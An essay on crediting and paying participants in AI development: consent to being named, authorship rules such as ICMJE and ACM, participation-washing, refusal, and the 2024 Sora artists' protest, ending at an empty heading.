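Suppose a tenant advises a housing agency on software for screening applicants and argues at every meeting that the agency should abandon it. The agency launches the software anyway and thanks her by name among "the residents who helped us build it". She did help, by finding several faults that the developers fixed. But most readers will conclude that she approves of the software, and her neighbours may blame her when it rejects their applications.

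Zong describes a related harm in research: non-disabled authors can gain credibility by adding a disabled co-author who had no real power over the work. Frank Elavsky's team tried to avoid this in their paper on Data Navigator, a toolkit for exploring charts with a keyboard, by stating what their blind co-designer, Lucas Nadolskis, had contributed. Elavsky told Zong that he wanted to be open about how small Nadolskis's involvement was and when Nadolskis had the power to decide.

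The acknowledgement would need to state the tenant's position as well as her role, such as "found faults in the software and advised against using it". A general notice that the people thanked may not agree with the agency is better than nothing, but it doesn't distinguish her from residents who loved the system.

Leaving out her name would protect her reputation but would not correct the false impression of agreement. An organiser can claim participants' approval without naming anyone, as staff did at the company described to Groves and colleagues. The agency should therefore report that residents objected, even if none of them wants to be named. If the group is very small, it should first check whether the wording would identify them.

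### Asking, confirming and revising

Agreeing to take part in a project doesn't include agreeing to be publicly identified. Ousidhoum and colleagues kept their survey respondents' identities private because people had shared their contact details mainly to hear about the results.

1. Before the work starts, ask about credit separately from participation, and pay the same fee whatever the answer. Masakhane's *Templates & Artifacts*, a toolkit for African language projects, has one form for consent to data collection and another agreement for contributors. Participants can also help to write the form, as African content moderators did in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025).
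2. Explain where the credit would appear and who might see it. Discuss any confidentiality agreement, and whether the credit could expose a colleague or relative.
3. Offer a range of choices. Zong suggests a full name, a first name, a pseudonym or a description such as "blind assistive technology expert". A participant may want her full name in the paper but no mention in the press.
4. Treat the answer as provisional. If someone doesn't answer, leave her name out, because adding a name later is much easier than withdrawing one.
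5. Once the results are known, show her the exact credit and the text around it, and ask again. Bloomsbury's *Example of Consent Form* promises interviewees a transcript and a copy of any public text based on the interview. When the researchers behind *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020) sent interviewees draft passages containing their quotations, nobody withdrew a quotation, but several quotations changed to remove identifying details.
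6. After publication, give her someone to contact about changes, and be honest about the limits. The organiser can correct its own website in a day, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.
7. Ask again before using her name for a new purpose, such as an advertisement or a sale to a different kind of customer.

An extra half hour from each of twenty participants would cost $200 at $20 an hour. That is small compared with the harm to someone who is fired because they were credited.

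An organiser can remove a contributor's name without removing their contribution. inclusivedesign.ca's *Contributor License Agreement* lets people leave a design workshop at any time but doesn't let them take back their contributions, which have become part of a collective work. Keeping the contributions can be fair to the other participants, who may have built on a drawing or an idea, but it gives the organiser no reason to keep displaying the name of someone who has left.

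A contributor who needs anonymity now may still want to use her experience later. The organiser can give her a signed letter describing her work, which she can show privately to an employer or funder. The organiser can also agree to add her name to the public record if she asks, perhaps after she has changed jobs.

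## Authorship for people who shape a system

When a project leads to a research paper, the organiser must decide whether to list any participants as authors. Authors' names appear in databases and citations, so they reach readers who would never look at the acknowledgements. Authors also approve the text and answer for it after publication. Publishers' rules are meant to keep this credit and responsibility together, but participants often do work that deserves authorship credit without getting a chance to approve the text or answer for it.

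### The publishers' rules

The best-known rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria, and an author should meet all of them.

1. **Contribution:** a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. **Drafting:** writing the draft, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content.
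3. **Approval:** final approval of the version that will appear.
4. **Accountability:** agreeing to answer for all aspects of the work, by making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Everyone who meets all four criteria should be an author. Anyone who meets fewer should appear in the acknowledgements, with a description of what they did. Raising money, providing general administrative support or proofreading is not enough on its own for authorship.

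Research on participatory AI often appears in computing venues, which have their own authorship rules. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2023) requires each author to be an identifiable human, to have made substantial intellectual contributions to some part of the work, and to take full responsibility for everything in the paper. Its example of such a contribution combines work on the study with drafting or revising the manuscript.

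ACM revised this policy in May 2026, according to the submission guide of ACM FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools* quotes the updated clauses on AI, under which ACM no longer asks authors to disclose AI help with writing but holds every named author accountable for problematic content, whatever the source.

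The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which publishes much of the research on small languages, has adopted ICMJE's criteria, as Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka (2024) explain in *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics*. But ACL's rules on changing author lists, published in October 2025, word the drafting criterion differently, including "providing and processing training and testing data" alongside drafting and reviewing. Read literally, this would require every author to handle data, which would rule out many theorists. ACL probably meant that data work can count toward authorship, but data workers can't rely on that interpretation.

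### The CRediT roles

CRediT, the standard list of contributor roles, describes what people did but does not determine who is an author. Solen and colleagues cite a count by Allen and colleagues, who found CRediT roles in about 850,000 papers from 2024, or 22.5 per cent of those they could search in full.

| CRediT role | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas and overall research goals |
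| Data curation | Annotating, cleaning and maintaining data |
| Formal analysis | Statistical, mathematical or computational analysis |
| Funding acquisition | Getting the money |
| Investigation | Running experiments or collecting evidence |
| Methodology | Developing methods or models |
| Project administration | Managing and coordinating the work |
| Resources | Supplying materials, samples, computing power or tools |
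| Software | Writing and testing code |
| Supervision | Leadership, oversight and mentoring |
| Validation | Checking that results can be reproduced |
| Visualization | Preparing figures and other presentations of the work |
| Writing – original draft | Writing the first version, including substantial translation |
| Writing – review & editing | Commenting on and revising the text |

ACM also prefers CRediT roles for acknowledgements, so a participant can receive credit for data curation without being an author. Other contributions don't fit these roles as easily. One researcher in Solen and colleagues' study said that recruiting people from communities takes time, dedication and skill and is a contribution in itself, but CRediT has no role for it. Other researchers couldn't find a role for the expertise that a partner from another field brings to a design.

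### Influence on the system and work on the paper

Bondi and colleagues' PACT framework bases authorship only on whether someone significantly influenced a project's design or implementation. The ICMJE criteria also require that person to have worked on the paper and to take responsibility for it.

Someone can therefore pass one test and fail the other. A tenant who persuades a team to drop facial recognition from its door locks has significantly influenced the design, but she isn't an author under ICMJE's rules unless she also reviews and approves the paper. A statistician who analyses the results after the team has finished the locks can qualify as an author without influencing the design.

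Organisers can avoid much of this conflict by using PACT's test to decide whom to invite to work on the paper and ICMJE's to decide whom to list as an author. A participant who has changed the system would then always be invited. If she declines, the acknowledgements should describe what she changed.

### People who never see the draft

Only people who receive a draft can revise or approve it, so an organiser can prevent a participant from meeting those criteria by withholding the draft. Suppose an elder persuades a team to change how it labels its data. The team writes the paper without showing it to her, then leaves her off the author list because she neither drafted nor approved it.

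ICMJE says that nobody should use its authorship criteria to disqualify colleagues by denying them the opportunity to draft or approve. Everyone who meets the contribution criterion should have the chance to take part in the review, drafting and final approval. ACL's rule is firmer. Cahill and colleagues write that people who have contributed to one point "must be invited to participate in the others". Under ACM's 2023 policy, everyone who meets the criteria should be listed, but there is no equivalent rule about invitations.

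A participant may find ICMJE's rule hard to enforce. The authors decide among themselves who qualifies, and journal editors don't settle disputes. If the authors can't agree, ICMJE sends the question to the institution where the work took place, which is likely to be the organiser's university. ACL sends disputes to its publication ethics committee, which is at least further from the project.

An invitation to become an author can also come too late for a conference's deadline. ACM FAccT fixes the author list when authors register their abstract, typically a week before the full paper is due. ACL allows no new authors after the submission deadline, although authors can change the list if they resubmit a rejected paper. An organiser that waits for reviewers' comments before showing participants the paper can still thank them, but can't add them as authors on that submission. ICMJE recommends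 deciding who qualifies for authorship while planning the work and adjusting the list as the work progresses.

A participant doesn't have to write academic English to meet the drafting criterion, because critical review is enough. A researcher could take the elder through a translated summary and the passages about the labels, record her comments, and return to show her the changes. At $20 an hour, three hours of this would cost $60. She would need to hear the paper's main claims as well as the part about her own work, since she would be approving the whole paper.

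The right to approve the text also gives a participant some power. If the draft says that the community endorsed the system and she knows it didn't, she can withhold her approval until the team corrects the sentence. The team may prefer to publish without her. Under ACL's rules, removing an author after submission requires approval from the programme chairs, an editor or the ethics committee. It also requires either the author's consent or seven days without an objection from any co-author.

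### Five contributors

Suppose a university builds a dataset for detecting abusive comments in a language with few speakers and plans to publish a paper about it. Five people from outside the university contribute.

| Contributor | What they did | ICMJE's contribution criterion | PACT's influence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elder | Explained that cousins insult each other affectionately, so the team added a label for joking | Probably met | Met |
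| First annotator | Labelled 3,000 comments by following fixed instructions | Arguable | Probably not met |
| Second annotator | Labelled 500 comments, found that people were misreading proverbs, and rewrote the instructions | Met | Met |
| Workshop guest | Spent an hour giving opinions the team had already heard | Not met | Not met |
| Coordinator | Recruited 40 speakers, and blocked the dataset's release until the team removed details that identified people | Probably met | Met |

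The university should invite the elder, the second annotator and the coordinator to work on the paper. If they accept and take part, they should be authors. The guest should be paid her fee and, if she wants, thanked in the paper.

The first annotator is the hardest case. Acquiring data can count as a substantial contribution, but ICMJE also gives "collected data" as an example of what to put in the acknowledgements. ACM requires an intellectual contribution. At 120 comments an hour, her labelling took 25 hours. That would be enough for one researcher in Solen and colleagues' study, who would make undergraduates authors for labelling data if they had worked more than ten hours and the team used their output. The researcher's own doctoral adviser gave no authorship for such work.

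Although hours are a good basis for wages, they are a poor basis for authorship because they don't show whether someone made any decisions about the research. The university should still treat the first annotator as it would treat a student who did the same job. If students in the laboratory become authors for 25 hours of labelling, she should too. Otherwise, the acknowledgements should credit her with labelling 3,000 comments, and the university should have told her at the start which further tasks could lead to authorship.

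The elder may have spent only two hours with the team. Solen and colleagues ask whether a one-hour engagement is worth authorship, and whether "a lifetime of experience consulted and extractively reused" is. The elder drew on a lifetime among people who insult their cousins, and that contribution changed what the dataset measures. If the workshop guest had made the same point in her one hour, she would have the same claim to authorship.

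Another test from the study is whether the paper would exist in the same form without this person. It is better for deciding whom to consider for authorship than for drawing up the final list. The elder passes easily, but so might a funder, or a neighbour who looked after the lead researcher's children before the deadline. The test also tends to miss people who do replaceable work in large numbers, because the paper would be much the same without any one of a thousand annotators.

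The coordinator might lose her claim to authorship if the team describes her work as general administration, even though the dataset might not exist without the speakers she found and she decided what it could safely contain. If she isn't already an author when the paper's submission deadline passes, ACL's rules prevent the team from adding her, even if she later blocks the release.

### How large language projects have drawn the line

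Projects on small languages have had to apply these rules to very large groups. Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages, published the 2020 translation paper by Nekoto and colleagues with nearly fifty named authors, who could then list it on their CVs. The author list opened with ∀, the logical symbol meaning "for all", which stood for the whole Masakhane community and so acknowledged contributors who were not named.

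SEACrowd, which gathers datasets in South-East Asian languages, awarded points for contributions such as documenting a dataset or writing code to load it. Anyone who earned 20 points qualified for co-authorship. The project's main paper, published in 2024, had about sixty authors.

A published threshold lets people know in advance what they are working towards, and makes it harder for a senior researcher to favour friends. But organisers have to decide beforehand which tasks earn points. If every completed task is worth 3 points, someone who completes seven has 21 and can become an author, while someone who completes six has 18 and can't, even if one of those six saved the project. The elder would have no points unless the organisers had thought to reward objections. A points system would be fairer to her if contributors could also nominate someone whose influence the task list had missed.

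Points also cover only ICMJE's contribution criterion, so everyone who reaches the threshold must still review the paper, approve it and accept responsibility for it.

The research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, ran a larger project called Aya, in which about 3,000 people in 119 countries helped write and check examples for training language models to follow instructions. The paper about the dataset had 33 authors, roughly one for every ninety contributors, and they included both volunteers and Cohere staff. Most contributors therefore had to rely on other forms of credit. The ratio alone doesn't show that anyone was wrongly left out, since some contributors submitted a few examples while others coordinated the work on a whole language.

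*Power to the People?* reports that ImageNet's makers used more than 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers in 167 countries to check roughly 14 million images. It also notes that publications presenting such datasets often fail to discuss these contributors. A list of 49,000 authors would tell readers very little, and many of the workers might not want to be on it. A paragraph stating how many people checked the images, where they lived and what they earned would describe their contribution much better.

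### Recommendations for authors

Ousidhoum and colleagues found in their survey that some contributors were not credited. To prevent this, they recommend making everyone who helps create a dataset an author, including people who curate the data or design the annotation process.

Ousidhoum and colleagues then recommend telling annotators that they are welcome to play a greater role, "possibly rising to the level of co-authors". This doesn't quite fit with their previous recommendation, since annotators are already involved in creating a dataset. But it is closer to ICMJE's rules and more useful to an annotator, because it comes with a list of tasks that can lead to authorship. She could help design the experiments, analyse the errors a model makes in her language, write a section of the paper, choose and explain culturally relevant examples, or describe the annotation process and the problems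 she noticed. An annotator who has labelled thousands of sentences is well placed to do several of these, and the organiser gets a better paper. Ousidhoum and colleagues adapted the advice from large annotation projects they had led.

Solen and colleagues more modestly recommend that authors consider including a contribution statement, which says what each person did. They say conferences should encourage these statements, offer flexible templates and exclude them from page limits, but not require them. ACM FAccT already does something similar by letting authors add an optional statement that doesn't count towards the page limit.

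A contribution statement can help people with less power. One researcher in the study had written down their contributions to argue for being first author. Another said they had been too afraid to discuss credit with their supervisors, who never raised the subject, and had published their first important paper alone, which they later regretted. Participants are likely to be in a similar position if the organiser doesn't raise the subject of credit with them.

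Other researchers in the study doubted that the statements would change much. An adviser who disagrees with a student's account still has the final say, and junior authors may feel pressure to list extra roles for senior ones. People also forget who did what. A participant has a better chance of fair credit if the team records contributions as the work happens and lets her correct the record.

The study can't show how common these views are. Solen and colleagues started with McNutt's recent collaborators and asked them to suggest others, and one researcher declined because they objected to contribution statements altogether. All 21 people in the study were academics, so it also lacks the views of research participants outside universities who had hoped to become authors.

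Willett, the participant who later became an author, joined because he knew a lot about contribution statements. He was an academic, and the team could easily see him as a colleague. An elder with equally relevant knowledge needs the same kind of invitation but is probably less likely to get one.

### Gift authorship

ACM's policy prohibits gift authorship, which its *Frequently Asked Questions* define as co-authorship given as a reward, payment or incentive to someone who didn't contribute significantly. An organiser might fear that adding community members to a paper would look like a reward, or like an attempt to make the project seem more inclusive than it was.

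This criticism would be fair in the case of the workshop guest. McNutt reports that potential study participants have several times asked him for authorship as a condition of taking part, and that he and his colleagues turned them down. The refusal was reasonable, because nobody could yet know whether these people would contribute enough. But they may have had good reason to ask, since participants who wait until the end often find the author list closed. An organiser can answer such a request by explaining which contributions would qualify and agreeing to invite anyone who makes one to be an author.

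The objection doesn't apply to the elder or the second annotator, because they changed the research. It applies better to senior people who lend only their names. According to the Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities*, author lists often include "honorary" authors who don't meet ICMJE's criteria. If a laboratory lists its director as an author for attending two meetings, it can't consistently exclude the elder for attending only one.

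### Responsibility for the whole paper

ICMJE's criteria allow for co-authors who can't check each other's work. An elder can share responsibility for a paper that includes a statistical analysis she can't check, and the statistician probably can't check her account of joking between cousins. An author must help to ensure that someone investigates any questions about the work. She should also know which co-authors are responsible for which parts, and have confidence in their integrity.

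The elder's confidence depends on how well the team has explained its work. She could ask what the main results are, how they might be wrong and who checked them. If the team can't answer in language she understands, it shouldn't ask her to approve the paper.

ACM's requirement that authors take full responsibility for all content is harder to meet, although ACM says that not all authors will necessarily be equally accountable. Mandryk (2023), in *ACM Publications Policy*, explains that references invented by a chatbot could count as falsified content. For violations that a reasonable person would have recognised, the penalties include a one-year publishing ban and a letter to each author's dean, chair or supervisor. A ban may matter little to an elder who never planned to publish again, but the retraction of a paper with her name on it could still embarrass her.

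Before a contributor agrees to be an author, the organiser should explain this risk and tell her whether anyone used AI to write the paper and who checked the references. If she doesn't want to accept responsibility for the whole text, the acknowledgements can describe her contribution in detail.

### Value outside universities

An academic can use a publication to get a job or a promotion. A bus driver who helped redesign a route-planning system may spend several evenings reading drafts of a paper and gain nothing from its publication. A fee, a working system or a letter to a future employer may be worth more to her.

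Still, some people outside universities use research credit to win grants or clients, and others value having their names on the work. One researcher in Solen and colleagues' study, who came from the film industry, would list every contributor as an author, because credit costs nothing and "can mean the world". Participants who become authors have to review the paper and answer for it, which is a reason to pay them for the extra hours and let them decide whether to take it on, rather than assume they aren't interested.

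### Authorship in place of wages

Organisers should pay annotators for their time even if they also make them authors. An organiser with little money may be tempted to offer only authorship, since the first annotator's 25 hours would cost $500 at $20 an hour and adding her name costs the university nothing. If she deserves authorship, it is for her contribution to the research, and the university should still pay her for the hours she spent labelling comments. If she doesn't deserve it, the university would be giving her gift authorship in place of wages. Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend paying annotators properly and giving them a route to authorship.

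Participants who were paid can still have a claim to credit, because payment doesn't change who had the idea. Organisers sometimes argue otherwise, but salaries don't disqualify professors from being authors of their research. None of ICMJE's four authorship criteria concerns payment.

Unpaid volunteers can reasonably prefer authorship to a small fee, particularly in a project like SEACrowd, where many contributors are researchers. But some may not reach the threshold for authorship. Someone who stops at 18 points has done nearly as much work as someone who reaches 20, but gets neither wages nor authorship. A project that can't pay should at least tell volunteers how many hours it is likely to take to reach the threshold, and its acknowledgements should name those who fall short.

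### Groups as authors

Some contributions belong to a group more than to any of its members. ICMJE allows a group to be named as the author if the paper identifies the members who take credit and responsibility for the work. These members must each meet all four authorship criteria. MEDLINE, a large database of medical research, can list the other members as collaborators.

ACM doesn't permit collective authorship, because it wants named individuals whom it can hold accountable. Each community member who qualifies as an author should be listed separately, and the acknowledgements can recognise the community as a whole. Mandryk writes that the publications committee of SIGCHI, ACM's group for research on how people use computers, knew that these criteria could prevent some authorship practices that people wanted.

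In June 2023, Queer in AI, an organisation of queer researchers, published a paper at FAccT about its own participatory work. The author list began with "Organizers of Queer in AI", followed by about fifty individuals. ACM had approved its authorship policy two months earlier, and under that policy a group submitting such a paper now should expect to list only the individuals.

Listing both group and individual names shows readers that the work came from an organisation and lets members show their own part in it. A group name alone could let a few leaders take credit for everybody's work. Members who want to stay anonymous can use pseudonyms under ACM's rules, as long as ACM has accurate contact details for the person behind each one.

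### Indigenous knowledge holders

Indigenous people can be authors under the ordinary rules when researchers involve them in the writing. Steven Bird, a computational linguist, and Dean Yibarbuk, a Bininj elder from northern Australia, co-wrote a 2024 paper on language technology and speech communities. Ousidhoum and colleagues cite it on how outside experts and language communities can work together. Anyone who cites the paper names Yibarbuk too, which wouldn't happen if he had only been interviewed for it.

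ICMJE asks editors to watch for papers that use data from low- and middle-income countries but exclude local researchers from authorship. Their absence should prompt questions and may lead to rejection. This safeguard is useful for a university researcher in Nairobi, but a team could satisfy it by listing that researcher and still leave out herders who supplied the knowledge.

An individual byline can also misrepresent knowledge that a community holds collectively. If the elder's explanation of joking insults appears under her name alone, readers may think she discovered or owns it. Other elders may object that she had no authority to publish it. The organiser should ask her who else needs to agree, and give them enough time to decide. If they agree, the paper can name her as an author and state which community the knowledge comes from and who approved its use. If the community decides that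 outsiders shouldn't have the knowledge, the paper should leave it out, even if the elder would be credited as an author.

Some Indigenous authors want to credit a place as well as people. Several geography papers list Bawaka Country, a Yolŋu homeland in northern Australia, as first author because the human authors regard the land as a source of their knowledge. In SIGCHI venues, according to Mandryk, landscapes may appear only in acknowledgements. Land can't answer questions about a paper's accuracy, but the people writing with Bawaka Country are also named as authors, so a publisher could accept such a byline and still have people to hold accountable.

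### Products without a paper

Companies release many AI products without publishing any research about them, so there may be no author list to join. They can still credit participants on a credits page in the product or in the documentation for a dataset. A dataset can also have a recommended citation that names the people who created it. The second annotator could put that citation on her CV, and other researchers would credit her whenever they used the data.

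The credit should include the version of the product the person worked on, so that if the company later removes the elder's label for joking insults, nobody thinks she approved the change.

If the company applies for a patent, the law may partly determine who gets credit. In the United States, anyone who contributed to the conception of a claimed invention is a joint inventor, whatever their job title. The application should therefore name any participant who devised part of the invention. Someone who only tested it or described a problem usually has no right to be named.

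Companies have fewer ways to credit participants when a product is confidential. A company that can't publish a participant's name can still write into her contract that she may describe her role on her CV and to potential clients. She should agree the wording with the company before the work starts, since she may no longer have a contact there when she needs to use it.

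## Whether fair pay and credit are enough

An organiser can pay its participants well, share its income with them and credit them accurately, and still build a system that nobody should build. Suppose a landlords' association wants software that predicts which tenants will complain about repairs, so that its members can avoid renting to them. It pays twenty tenants $40 an hour to test the software and lists them as authors on the resulting paper. Although those twenty have no grounds to complain about pay or credit, every other tenant in the city has good reason to object to the software, and the association can now tell them that tenants helped to design it.

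Critics of participation draw a general argument from cases like this.

1. The organiser fixes the system's purpose before it invites anyone.
2. Participation makes the finished system look legitimate.
3. Participants who are well paid and properly credited add to that appearance.
4. So if the project is unjust, fair terms for participants can strengthen it.

Someone who accepts this argument can still think participants deserve pay and credit. Pay and credit settle what the organiser owes participants, but most of the people a system affects never take part.

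### From development projects to AI

The worry is much older than AI. *Power to the People?* traces it to British colonial policy in the 1920s, when officials governed through local chiefs and used the chiefs' involvement to claim legitimacy. A French poster from May 1968 conjugates the verb "participate" but ends with "they profit".

By the end of the twentieth century, participation was standard practice in international development. In their collection *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (2001), Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari asked whether it had itself become an unjust use of power. They asked whether outside facilitators override legitimate local ways of deciding, whether group discussions favour people who are already powerful, and whether participatory methods crowd out others that would work better. In one chapter, the anthropologist David Mosse describes a farming project in India where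 villagers' stated needs came to match what they thought the project could deliver. Project staff could then present their own plans as local knowledge.

Sloane and colleagues brought this criticism to machine learning under the name "participation-washing". They point to city planning, where some authorities require workshops before they grant a permit. Developers can hold the workshop, ignore what people say and still get the permit. They are more pessimistic about companies, writing that it "appears impossible" to design machine-learning products that are genuinely just, given the industry's extractive logic. They assert this without arguing for it, and their own recommendations assume that companies can at least treat people less unjustly. The claim also gives participants little guidance, because it applies to both captioning software and the landlords' prediction tool. A Deaf customer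 could reasonably help with the captions whatever she thinks of the industry.

*Power to the People?* describes five more specific limits of participation, and paying every participant generously wouldn't remove any of them. A company's workshop can't replace democratic government, particularly for matters such as policing, because citizens have rights against a government that participants don't have against a company. Including someone in a group doesn't mean she has taken part in its decisions. Companies can co-opt even grassroots work, for example by building products from data that volunteers released for their own language. The benefits of participation, such as confidence and new contacts, are hard to measure, so a cost-benefit analysis may miss them. Participants also have to learn a good deal before they can judge a system, and that burden affects who takes part and why.

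### Whether the purpose is already fixed

In public projects, designers have often made the main decisions elsewhere before participants arrive, according to work by Lodato and DiSalvo cited in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026). The workshops then mostly ease the system's introduction. For example, *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* recounts that Detroit police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Residents argued against it at several later hearings, but the council renewed the contract in 2020.

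Other projects start with less already decided. Participants helped to formulate the problem in most of the projects in Mushkani's atlas. Masakhane's translation project had no fixed roles, and its members voted on meeting agendas. Young's explanation for the difference is that people get few chances to question a product's premise when organisers use participation to adapt an existing product. Methods from fields such as social work, by contrast, tend to produce smaller systems for needs that a community has identified itself.

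So the first premise is true of many projects, especially commercial ones, but not of participation as such. Setting a project's purpose in advance isn't always a fault, either. For example, few patients would object if a hospital decided to shorten its waiting times and then asked them how to do it.

### Whether taking part lends legitimacy

Taking part in a decision does not necessarily lead people to accept it. In the experiment reported in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants gave interviews, voted or did both before learning the outcome. Some rejected the decision as illegitimate and asked for vote tallies and counterarguments. Their willingness to accept an outcome depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent.

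Outsiders are less able to judge, because they usually see only what the organiser recorded. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* calls this problem the "legibility trap". Public agencies need records that they can file and audit, such as attendance figures and coded feedback. A request to change a form fits easily into these records, but a demand to abandon the whole system has no obvious place in them. In Pennsylvania, a process evaluation reports that meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families. Affected families had told researchers that the tool treated poverty as a sign of bad parenting, but no official document in the study records the county considering that objection.

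This is a close reading of three cases chosen to illustrate the theory, so it can't show how common the trap is. The Detroit analysis also relies on a radio station's report of the council vote, which is weak evidence of what the council's own records left out. The same report records opposition that anyone citing the hearings as a sign of consent has to account for. Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the council that the police were using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it.

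A company can also gain a reputation for listening by asking for advice it barely uses. Peter and Devlin (2025) report in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that Anthropic adopted only one principle from its public vote in its later models, and that it acknowledged how little the public's principles overlapped with its own. That candour makes "washing" too strong a word, but a reader who knows only that the public was involved will overestimate the public's influence.

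### Whether fair terms make things worse

There is less evidence that pay and credit add to a project's legitimacy, and they could raise or lower it. Paying participants removes an obvious charge of exploitation, but people may also discount the views of a paid panel, as they discount advertisements. An acknowledgement that reports a participant's objections makes the system look worse.

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office has a 50 per cent chance of getting approval for software that would wrongly stop 1,000 people's payments each year. Recruiting a well-paid panel of claimants would raise that chance to 70 per cent, and fixing the faults the panel finds would reduce the number of people affected to 800 a year.

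| | Chance of approval | Wrongful stops a year if approved | Expected wrongful stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No panel | 50% | 1,000 | 500 |
| Panel | 70% | 800 | 560 |

The panel improves the software, but claimants can expect to be worse off because of the panel. It would do more good than harm only if it brought the number of errors below about 714. If the software were certain to go ahead anyway, the panel would spare 200 people a year from errors. Someone deciding whether to join should therefore ask how likely the project is to fail without her, though she will seldom get a reliable answer.

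Paying the panel badly would wrong its members and protect no other claimant. The office could do more for claimants by letting the panel publish its objections before the approval decision and by agreeing in advance on an error rate at which it would abandon the software.

### Participants who change or stop a system

People do sometimes stop a system they object to. The tenants of Atlantic Towers in Brooklyn filed a formal objection to their landlord's plan for facial recognition locks with the state housing agency, whose permission he needed, and he dropped the plan in November 2019. But he had never asked them to help design the locks. They won as opponents, and they had a regulator to appeal to.

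Oakland, California, has built some of this power into its procedures. Residents campaigned against a surveillance centre at the port, and in 2016 the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission. The council may now approve surveillance technology only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. The commission is still advisory, and its nine volunteers had no full-time staff to get information out of city departments. In 2021 a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commission had requested.

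Stakeholder feedback can also lead an organisation to drop a feature or a whole system before building it, as *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) notes, but many organisations consult only people with commercial ties to them. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examines abandoned systems and finds that most had already been in use. Typically, critics discovered a harm, publicised it and argued with the owner until the owner decided to repair or abandon the system. Public cases probably undercount early successes, because systems dropped at the workshop stage seldom make the news. Even so, outside pressure seems to be the usual way to stop a system.

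Dalal and colleagues, who invented the case of Thuy, want better terms for people like her, partly because a few companies already have so much say over AI. They say they are not criticising the involvement of marginalised communities or asking anyone to end existing projects. Their position is reasonable where the product could be worth having, as more accurate pictures of Vietnam could be, but better terms would not justify the landlords' software.

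### Refusal

Refusal is a deliberate decision not to take part, supply data or accept a system, often because taking part would suggest that the system is acceptable. Someone who doesn't respond to an invitation isn't necessarily refusing, since they may be busy or may never have seen it. *Power to the People?* counts abstention, collective refusal and silent protest as forms of participation. This rightly treats refusers as people with a view, but organisers shouldn't use it to include them in participant totals.

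Abstaining has a drawback, because if five opponents resign from a panel of twelve, the remaining seven can approve the system unanimously. Refusal is most effective when the organiser needs these particular people and they refuse together and say why in public. A lone claimant who quietly ignores an email from the benefits office will probably change nothing. She might do better to join on the condition that the office publishes her objections, and resign if it breaks that promise. Neither joining nor refusing makes her responsible for what the office does.

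Organisers should give people enough information to refuse knowingly, which the sociologist Ruha Benjamin calls informed refusal, and should not punish those who decline. Sloane and colleagues ask companies to offer an alternative to data-labelling CAPTCHAs and not to penalise users who won't write reviews. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) describes a project that offered small businesses an AI planning tool called BizChat. People who opted out of the accompanying research could still use the whole tool.

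Organisers should also report refusals. Kim and colleagues found that researchers usually documented successful recruitment and left out the failures, although a record of who declined could show which communities are missing and why. Leaving out refusals can reverse a result. Suppose a city invites 40 residents to advise on cameras, and 15 accept. Of these, 12 support the cameras, so the city reports 80 per cent support. But 20 of the 25 who decline tell the city they are doing so because they oppose the cameras. Among the 35 residents who express a view, support is 34 per cent.

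The city should publish residents' reasons for refusing only with their permission, and without names unless they want to be named. It shouldn't press people to explain themselves. If it interviews a resident for an hour about why she refused, it should pay her for the hour.

### The Sora protest

In 2024, OpenAI gave some 300 artists free early access to Sora, its unreleased tool for making videos from text. On 26 November, a group of them let anyone use Sora through a page they posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They also published an open letter, *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, in which Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had invited them as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". They objected that hundreds of artists were testing for bugs and giving feedback unpaid for a company worth $150 billion, while only a few would win a small prize and a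 screening. They also objected to "art washing", by which they meant using artists to persuade the world that Sora was good for art. They said OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They were not against AI as a tool for artists.

OpenAI closed early access after three hours. People had made 217 videos by then (Elwes, 2024, *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*). The protesters had shared their access but not the model, so the damage to OpenAI was limited. The company responded that participation was voluntary and that artists had no obligation to give feedback or even use the tool. It said it had given them free access and would keep supporting artists through grants and events (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (The Decoder, 2024) adds that artists had to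 use Sora responsibly and keep details confidential.

The protesters were a minority of the programme's participants. There were about 20 of them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*, and another participant, André Allen Anjos, said they didn't speak for most of the artists. Quartz reported that more than 630 people had signed the letter by the next morning, but anyone could sign. When Artnet asked the protesters whether a public release would address their concern about gatekeeping, they declined to answer.

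#### The complaint about pay

One artist from the programme defended its terms in Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024). He called them "more than fair" because he got an early advantage over other professionals, exposure, and travel paid for by OpenAI. He admitted that the prizes of around $1,500 were low, but said nobody had to compete for them.

Sora later came with a $200-a-month subscription. At that price, nine months of access would be worth $1,800, the same as 90 hours of work at $20 an hour. An artist who wanted the tool and tested it for fewer than 90 hours could consider access a fair exchange for the work, but an artist who spent 300 hours finding faults or had no use for the videos could not.

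The artists' ordinary use of Sora was valuable to OpenAI even without feedback, which weakens OpenAI's point that feedback was optional. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) says that more than 300 early users made over 500,000 requests, about 1,700 each, and that this data informed improvements to the model and its safeguards. A fee for testing, or a clear statement beforehand that access was the compensation, would have addressed most of this complaint.

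#### The complaint about publicity

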